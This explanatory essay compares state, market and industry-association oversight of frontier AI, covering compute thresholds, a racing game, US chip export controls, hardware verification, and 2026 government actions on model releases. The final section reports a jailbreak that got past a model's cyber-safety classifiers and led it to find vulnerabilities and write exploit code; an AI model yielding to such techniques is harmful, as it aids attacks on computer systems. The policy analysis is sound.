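# State, market or industry association: who should coordinate the oversight of frontier AI

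## The three regimes and what they would oversee

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them on very large numbers of specialized chips. Governments worry that such models could help people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons, and that a developer could lose control of its own model. Oversight of frontier AI means finding out what the developers are building and, where necessary, making them change it, delay it or stop. Much of the public argument is about how strict that oversight should be. Another question is who should coordinate it: a public authority, a market under public rules, or the developers acting together.

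Under state coordination, a public authority sets binding limits or conditions on developers and enforces them itself. A market mechanism steers developers through prices, liability or competition between private providers, under rules set by the state. Developers might have to buy permits, carry insurance, or hire one of several competing auditors. Firms in an industry form and fund an industry association, which sets standards for its members. Some associations, usually called self-regulatory organizations, also have legal power over their members and exercise it under a public regulator, as in American stockbroking.

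The division into state, market and association goes back to a 1985 article by the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the American political scientist Philippe Schmitter. Its Polish edition, *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo* (Streeck and Schmitter, 2015), starts from three familiar answers to how social order is possible: communities rest on solidarity, markets on dispersed competition, and states on hierarchical control. Streeck and Schmitter add the association, which works by negotiation within and between organized groups, and argue that its logic does not reduce to the other three. Community matters less for frontier AI, where the parties are large competing companies, although Streeck and Schmitter doubt that associations can be stable without some remnant of community.

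### Command, price and membership

A state's arrangements rest on legal command. Officials issue rules, and people comply because they fear punishment and expect predictable treatment. Streeck and Schmitter see implementation as the weak point. Officials are far from the people they regulate and know less about those people's conduct than the people themselves do, so a rule may be badly aimed or go unenforced. Officials also have to persuade the groups that lose by a rule to cooperate with it.

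Prices coordinate a market. Buyers and sellers take part for material gain and are bound only by their contracts. Markets fail when participants need something that none of them has a reason to pay for alone, and safety research that every developer can copy is a plausible example. Competition also produces losers, who then organize to change the rules in their own favour.

An association depends on having members. Its leaders offer the government those members' obedience, and offer the members a say in the rules and some protection from the government. Members accept this because it makes the future more predictable and gives each of them a proportionate share. Weak and scattered groups, such as farmers, benefit from the arrangement. Companies that can prosper alone, by competing or by lobbying ministers directly, have much less reason to join, and frontier developers seem to be such companies.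 Streeck and Schmitter also warn that an elected government may dismantle the arrangement, officials may ban it to protect their own powers, and courts may strike it down under competition law. The bargaining is often informal and secret, which does not help its legitimacy among the groups it excludes.

Oversight by an association is attractive because the people who negotiate the rules also enforce them, and they know the members' business. In Streeck and Schmitter's account, firms submit to it because they expect the state to impose something worse, and rarely out of public spirit. They consider that threat indispensable, so self-regulation needs a state strong enough to regulate directly if it chose to. A public backstop, meaning a government power to step in when private oversight fails, puts the threat into law. The threat disappears if the overseer is captured, meaning that it comes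 to serve the firms it oversees.

Streeck and Schmitter's evidence comes largely from Western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, from countries such as Austria, Sweden and West Germany, where chambers and unions had decades to settle into their roles. We can learn less from it about a young industry with a few very rich firms. In his introduction to their work, the sociologist Bob Jessop objects more generally that they do not explain how a group's interests are reconciled with the public interest, and that they pay little attention to parties, social movements or the press. But in *Private interest government* (Streeck and Schmitter, 1985), a book they edited in the same year, they ask whether the state could hand over certain public tasks in specific sectors of the economy, and do not propose associations as a system for a whole society. The question arises in the same form for AI.

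### From chips to release

Development begins with accelerators, the chips used for training, which perform the arithmetic of machine learning far faster than ordinary processors. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. An overseer can identify buyers from a few order books and stop a delivery, but it sees much less after the sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that restrictions on buyers presuppose some way of checking who uses a chip later, which existing export rules do not provide.

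The chips go into data centres, which are hard to hide because their power use is metered and infrared cameras can detect their heat. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer already records, for billing, which chips the developer used, for how long, and over what network. Ansari counts these records as usable today. Cloud companies could also check the identity of large customers, as banks do, though a customer turned away by one company can spread the work over several. At this step, an overseer with the legal power can refuse a data centre's building permit or order a cloud company to cut off a customer. But the overseer's information is coarse. Climate simulation also draws a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report on it.

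The next stage is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that fix the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An overseer can require developers to give notice before a run. Belfield imagines that duty growing into a requirement for a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and in time into prior approval like that required for rocket launches. During the run, the overseer can compare the notice with what the data centre is doing. One proposal is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unannounced run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Software that monitors power, network traffic and chip activity has also identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari notes that this result holds for cooperative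 settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer that disguises its work. An overseer can halt a run before the model is finished, but at that point no one can test what the finished model would be able to do.

When the training run ends, the developer's own staff may use the model well before any customer does. A rule that begins at release comes too late to cover this internal use or to prevent theft of the model's weights before then. From outside, internal use looks like ordinary data-centre activity, so overseers need usage logs, employees who report problems, or outside testers with access to the model to detect it. To stop it, they need a legal power over use as well as sale. The weights are a file that a thief can copy. RAND, an American research organization, has defined five levels of security for them. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met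 even the third, which should be enough to hold off criminal syndicates and insiders.

Release is the step everyone can see. Independent testers can try the model, and a regulator with the necessary power can withhold approval until the developer runs more tests or adds safeguards. Belfield calls this arrangement release gate regulation. After release, the developer can still withdraw a model it offers as a hosted service, but not one whose weights it has published. Along the whole path, the earlier an overseer acts, the more it can prevent but the less it knows about the model.

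### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, reaching 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and 10^26 FLOP after 289 days. An overseer who knows the number of chips and the dates of the run can thus roughly check the developer's figure.

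A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield described 10^26 as the emerging standard in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 lies between the two, at about 2 × 10^25 on his figures, while GPT-2 used 2 × 10^21, ten thousand times less. Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because it can be estimated in advance. Belfield grants that a rule tied directly to dangerous capabilities would be better targeted, but people often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, or even after customers have it.

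Compute suits this role because of its physical properties. Ansari lists three: it is detectable, since training needs buildings and power; excludable, since a government can keep chips from a buyer; and quantifiable in FLOP. Compute also has few suppliers, so an overseer has few firms to deal with. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages to the same degree, because anyone who holds a copy can make another in private.

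Compute thresholds go out of date, though. The training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, by Ansari's account, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months. A threshold that only the largest model crosses today will cover many ordinary models in a few years unless someone raises it. Thresholds can also miss capable models, because better algorithms can yield the same capability from fewer operations. A developer can use distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) or fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a modest amount of new data) to produce a capable model whose last stage of training used little compute. It can also split a run between sites so that each reports less than the threshold. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals depend on scale remaining important, and that they would be much weaker if large algorithmic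 gains or distributed training arrived.

The figures come from the developers, and Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of verifying them. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that track its operations, but they were meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, tamper-resistant meters would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The legal basis is also fragile, because the American reporting duties on which Belfield built his scheme came from an executive order that a new administration revoked in January 2025. For now, a threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a model is.

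### The racing problem

Even a developer that wants to be careful may hesitate to go slowly while a competitor rushes. In the game below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to rush or to take care, which might mean finishing the safety tests before release. In each cell, the first number is what A earns and the second is what B earns.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
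| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore earns 1 more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation that fails even though everybody understands the problem. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, applies it to AI development and reviews the main reason for hope, repetition. Developers that meet repeatedly can sustain care by punishing whoever defected last time, provided they are patient, the game has no foreseeable end and each can see what the others did. Dasdan thinks these conditions fail in AI. That seems right for internal use, which competitors cannot observe, but less obviously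 right for public releases, which they can. The payoffs are also an assumption. A developer that expected to lose more than 1 from its own haste, through an accident or a damaged reputation, would be careful without an overseer.

Where the payoffs do hold, an overseer can change them. Suppose that it detects rushing with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. Rushing now costs *p* × *F* on average, and care is the better choice when

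*p* × *F* > 1.

If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty must exceed 4, and if it is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed 10. These figures assume that rushing gives a developer an advantage worth 1. If the advantage were worth 10, every penalty would have to be ten times as large. False alarms also raise the required penalty. If the overseer detects 25 per cent of rushed work but also punishes careful developers by mistake 5 per cent of the time, rushing raises the chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.05), which is 5. A penalty also can't take more than the developer has, so a company with only 4 to lose can be deterred only if the chance of detection is above 25 per cent.

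Under state coordination, the penalty for rushing is typically a fine, or an order to stop that costs the developer as much. With a fine of 5 and a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 1.25. A developer then does better by taking care, whether its competitor is careful (3 against 2.75 for rushing) or rushes (1 against 0.75).

A price works differently, because developers pay it every time, not just when somebody catches them. If rushing is worth 1 more to a developer than taking care, an insurer can remove the incentive to rush by charging careless developers 1.2 more than careful ones, as long as it can tell them apart. If it can do so only half the time, the surcharge has to exceed 2. A price on compute works only if rushing uses more compute. Suppose a permit costs 1.2 per unit, and a developer in a hurry uses two units where a careful one uses one. The hurried developer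 pays an extra 1.2, which outweighs the gain from rushing. But if both use the same amount of compute, they pay the same, and rushing is still worth 1 more. Permits can therefore limit the total amount of training without making any single run more careful.

An association's distinctive penalty is expulsion, and an expelled firm loses whatever membership is worth. The benefits of membership might include shared warnings about security flaws, or customers who buy only from members. Since the association's staff know the industry, they may detect more than a ministry would. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, membership has to be worth more than 2 to deter a violation. If it is worth less than 1, even certain detection would not be enough, and the expelled firm could carry on outside. A government can raise the value of membership by buying only from members or by making membership a condition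 of doing business. Streeck and Schmitter expect associations to escape the prisoner's dilemma in this way, through trust between organizations backed by delegated public authority.

### Conditions and questions

An overseer's ability to impose such a penalty depends on state capacity, political incentives and firm structure. State capacity is the staff, expertise, information and legal power a government has to make and enforce a rule. It affects both the chance of detecting a violation and whether firms expect to be fined. Political incentives are what officials and legislators gain or lose by overseeing the industry strictly. A large penalty deters nobody if ministers would be embarrassed to use it. Firm structure covers how many developers there are, how alike they are, and what chips, data centres and other businesses they own. A few similar firms can watch one another more easily than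 many different ones can, and a firm that designs its own chips and runs its own cloud is harder to cut off from computing power.

Five questions help compare the arrangements. What does the overseer see (chip sales, electricity use, notices from the developer, or the model itself)? What can it stop, and at which step between the chips and the release? Who pays for the inspectors and the tests? An overseer funded by fees from the firms it examines has a motive to keep them content, while one funded by taxes depends on the next budget. How fast do its rules change, given that frontier training compute can grow tenfold in less than two years? And who can avoid oversight, whether by training abroad, staying below a threshold or declining to join? In the game above, a developer who escapes the penalty can rush and earn 4, while a careful competitor subject to it earns 1.

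## American chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants the licences and investigates violations. This is the largest working example of a state rationing training compute. BIS rations it mainly by the buyer's nationality and does not consider how safely anyone trains a model, so an American developer can buy as many chips as it can pay for. The controls are still useful evidence because any overseer of compute would also have to decide which chips matter and find out who actually has them.

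### How a chip comes under control

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The October 2022 rules also considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could escape them by slowing that connection. A year later BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also began requiring advance notice for some chips just below the limits.

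An exporter must apply for a licence to ship a chip above the limits to a restricted country. In October 2023 BIS extended this requirement to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through third countries. Officials judge applications either case by case or under a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse an application unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and it keeps that authority when somebody builds the chip into a server elsewhere.

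Exporters must also know their customers. If a buyer will not explain who owns it or who will use the chips, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. BIS officers abroad check whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS can also put a company it distrusts on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell that company any controlled item, and officials usually refuse. BIS can fine exporters who break the rules, and the Justice Department can prosecute them.

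### From near-prohibition to sales for a fee

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and given many countries a quota of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

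The larger reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, if the government received 25 per cent. BIS implemented this in a January 2026 rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) adds that the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips when they come from a third country.

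*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. The figures come from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. In the previous section's training example, 10,000 chips needed 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 150,000 would need 19 days. However, none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

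Rules since 2023 had barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but apparently not from renting them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this growth to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with a rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, except for American companies that report their shipments monthly, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

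Twelve million TPP equals the performance of about 750 H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, a company with that many would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26, so the limit is low enough to rule out frontier training at a single rented site. The limit is hard to reconcile with the H200 policy, under which Tencent had approval to own 200 times as many chips. The rule's legal basis may not hold either. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS now maintains that the ban on renting has applied since 2023.

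### Staff, fines and smuggled chips

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to enforce these and all other American export controls, with about a dozen working abroad. These figures come from *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled employees had left the department in 18 months. The Atlantic reported that BIS agents had served as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and attributed them to threats against him.

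The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year and asked for $450 million for 2027, partly to hire about 290 more agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). A Senate bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $414.2 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

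Export control fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (Mondaq, 2026). The largest recent settlement, $252 million from Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking equipment. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over design software, and Bosch paid $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software. All three are established firms with assets to lose, and none of the cases was about AI chips. BIS is also pursuing criminal cases over alleged attempts to send servers with advanced chips through third countries. The people in these cases may be harder to deter. If a reseller earns $1 million on a diverted shipment and the authorities catch one shipment in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter the reseller, and a shell company will never be able to pay that much.

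Nobody has publicly established how many chips reach China illegally. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion relatively small. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, probably after several resales, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He gave no quantity. An estimate would have to compare the number of chips sold with the number still at their declared sites, which BIS has too few people abroad to count.

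### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and was a major Nvidia customer. In 2024 American authorities began investigating it for possible export violations. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), summarizing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list the next month. BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, which is enough to list a company without finding that it diverted anything.

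The other claims about Megaspeed are allegations. Senator Elizabeth Warren has cited reports that its chips turned up in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it complies with American law, and Huang testified that he did not believe it had diverted chips. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang has admitted having an affair, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese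 state outlet.

The listing's effect is also unclear. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, argues that it has little effect because BIS left out the provision that would extend it to foreign-made chips (reported in HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). For the most advanced chips, this gap may be smaller than he suggests, since the remote-access rule already requires a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the listed firms are based.

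### Checking chips after the sale

A licence officer sees a chip once, on paper, before it leaves. Hardware verification would let the authorities check it again later. The various checks prove quite different things:

| Check | What a good result would show | What it would leave open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip identities | Who last declared that they own the chip | Whether they still have it | Proposed |
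| Inspection of a data centre | That the chips are in the racks that day | What happens after the visit | In use, with few inspectors |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Who is using it, perhaps from another country | Nvidia offers software; a pending bill would require location or inventory checks |
| Customer check by the data centre | Who rents the capacity and who owns that company | Whether the ownership papers are honest | Expected of exporters since November |
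| Meter on the chip | How much computation the chip has done | For whom, and for what purpose | No working prototype |

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. Inspectors should visit a chip that never answers. The method fails if someone can copy the key from the chip.

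The American chip industry's trade association has called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though nobody has shown that the software would withstand an owner determined to defeat it. For now, Nvidia also runs the check on processors it profits from selling.

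Some proposals would go further and control the chip itself. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits on the chip hold an allowance that shrinks with every computation, and the chip stops working unless the authorities renew the allowance. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because hardware that resists every attack is unachievable.

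### Revenue, rivalry and Congress

Chip makers have a lot to gain from looser rules. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, about ten times BIS's annual budget. In 2025 the company lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers first claim on advanced chips, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The fees of 15 and 25 per cent also gave the government a financial interest in exports.

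Relations with China have also led Washington to both tighten and loosen the rules. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the agency suspended this change for a year in November, after trade talks with China. Between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, BIS added no companies to the list, and Washington held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026). Officials were also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

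Congress has mostly wanted stricter controls than the White House. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, although the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. The bill would let Congress block individual licences, much as it can block arms sales (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November Huang's admission and the Democrats' election victory gave the bill's sponsors new momentum. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

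Even before Huang resigned, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act contained the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for half a century, and the sponsors were pressing to keep all three measures in the final version. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the block would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the Match Act, Washington would first negotiate with its allies over chipmaking equipment for China, then impose controls on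 their companies if necessary. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The administration had helped draft the bills but had not endorsed them as of 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

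### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Supporters of the controls credit them with preserving an American lead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts attributes that lead largely to dominance in computing power. Belfield judged in 2024 that the controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's ability to buy or build high-end chips. Chinese companies afterwards rented capacity across Southeast Asia and sought permission to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s, an older chip. This suggests that they could not get enough computing power at home, though it does not show how many months they lost.

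Huang, by contrast, told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the controls created a market for Chinese suppliers. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares this with what happened after Congress voted in 1998, with his support, to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He says foreign manufacturers then learned to build satellites without American parts.

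His argument is plausible for the long run, but the figures are not enough to settle it. They count chips without measuring how powerful each one is, and Huawei might have grown without the controls. They also do not show whether Chinese developers have more computing power than they would have had with free access to Nvidia's products. The rental route complicates both cases. If Chinese developers trained on rented American chips between 2023 and 2026, their progress in those years is little evidence of what a tighter restriction would have done. The controls probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but the evidence that they greatly delayed Chinese models is much weaker.

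### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield would instead use control over chips to bring companies and countries under oversight. A government would let a company gather enough advanced chips for frontier training only if it joined the domestic oversight scheme, with its notices, audits and safety tests. Internationally, a Secure Chips Agreement would close the chip market to countries whose oversight an international agency had not certified. He expects the threat of losing access to remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that stockpiled them and then left the scheme would soon fall behind. He estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips, so the burden on everyone else would be small.

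Controlling chip sales within the United States looks more workable than the smuggling record might suggest. A frontier developer there needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that are easy to find, and it cannot easily pose as a shell company in another country. The main obstacle is legal. BIS controls exports, so Congress would have to authorize controls on domestic sales. The government would also need a way to restrict developers such as Google, which designs its own chips and would lose little if Nvidia refused to supply it.

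The international half has fared worse. The Diffusion Rule came closest to it, with quotas for countries and security conditions for foreign data centres, but Washington dropped it before anyone had to comply. The H200 policy required a fee, a laboratory test and customer screening, but set no conditions on how the buyer would test its models. A foreign government asked to build an oversight regime in return for chips could reasonably wonder whether the next president would just charge a percentage fee instead. Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking. In 2024 he thought that smuggling was minor and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. Huang's admission and Huawei's shipments make both judgements less certain. A developer unable to buy chips could also rent them abroad, and BIS took three years to write a rule that clearly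 covered this.

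## Washington's control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the American government began to intervene at the other end of development, when a finished model reaches its customers. Within two weeks it used an export control order to force two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Officials were still designing a voluntary process for such cases, and they showed developers a draft in August. The measures rested on different powers and left the developers with different options:

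| | June order and August process | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's general authority | Export control law | None cited; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Who decided | The director of the National Security Agency says which models qualify; developers choose whether to take part | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices made the request |
| Evidence | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | A report by Amazon researchers and, officials say, their own assessment | Previews and technical testing |
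| Time | Up to 30 days | 18 days | About two weeks |
| Appeal | None | Possibly to the head of BIS; otherwise a lawsuit | No order to appeal against |

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the official text (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also help officials choose those partners.

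The order uses performance in cyber tests, rather than a compute threshold, to determine which models it covers. Belfield thought this kind of rule was better targeted, but it can apply only once there is a model to test. The definition also excludes any model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The length of the review was disputed until late. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

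The order does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision therefore cannot appeal it, although it can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the process could miss risks if major developers refused or the review was too short. But the order left every department's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one.

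### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

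At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

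Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had provided the evidence. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

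Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are correct, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

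Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but a letter of this kind does not need their consent. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove the order wrong, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a specific weakness, but it leaves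 open what CAISI had concluded before Lutnick signed the order.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organizations and their foreign staff. He wrote in a letter seen by Axios that the company had by then addressed the risks (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to 9to5Mac, the company had also agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

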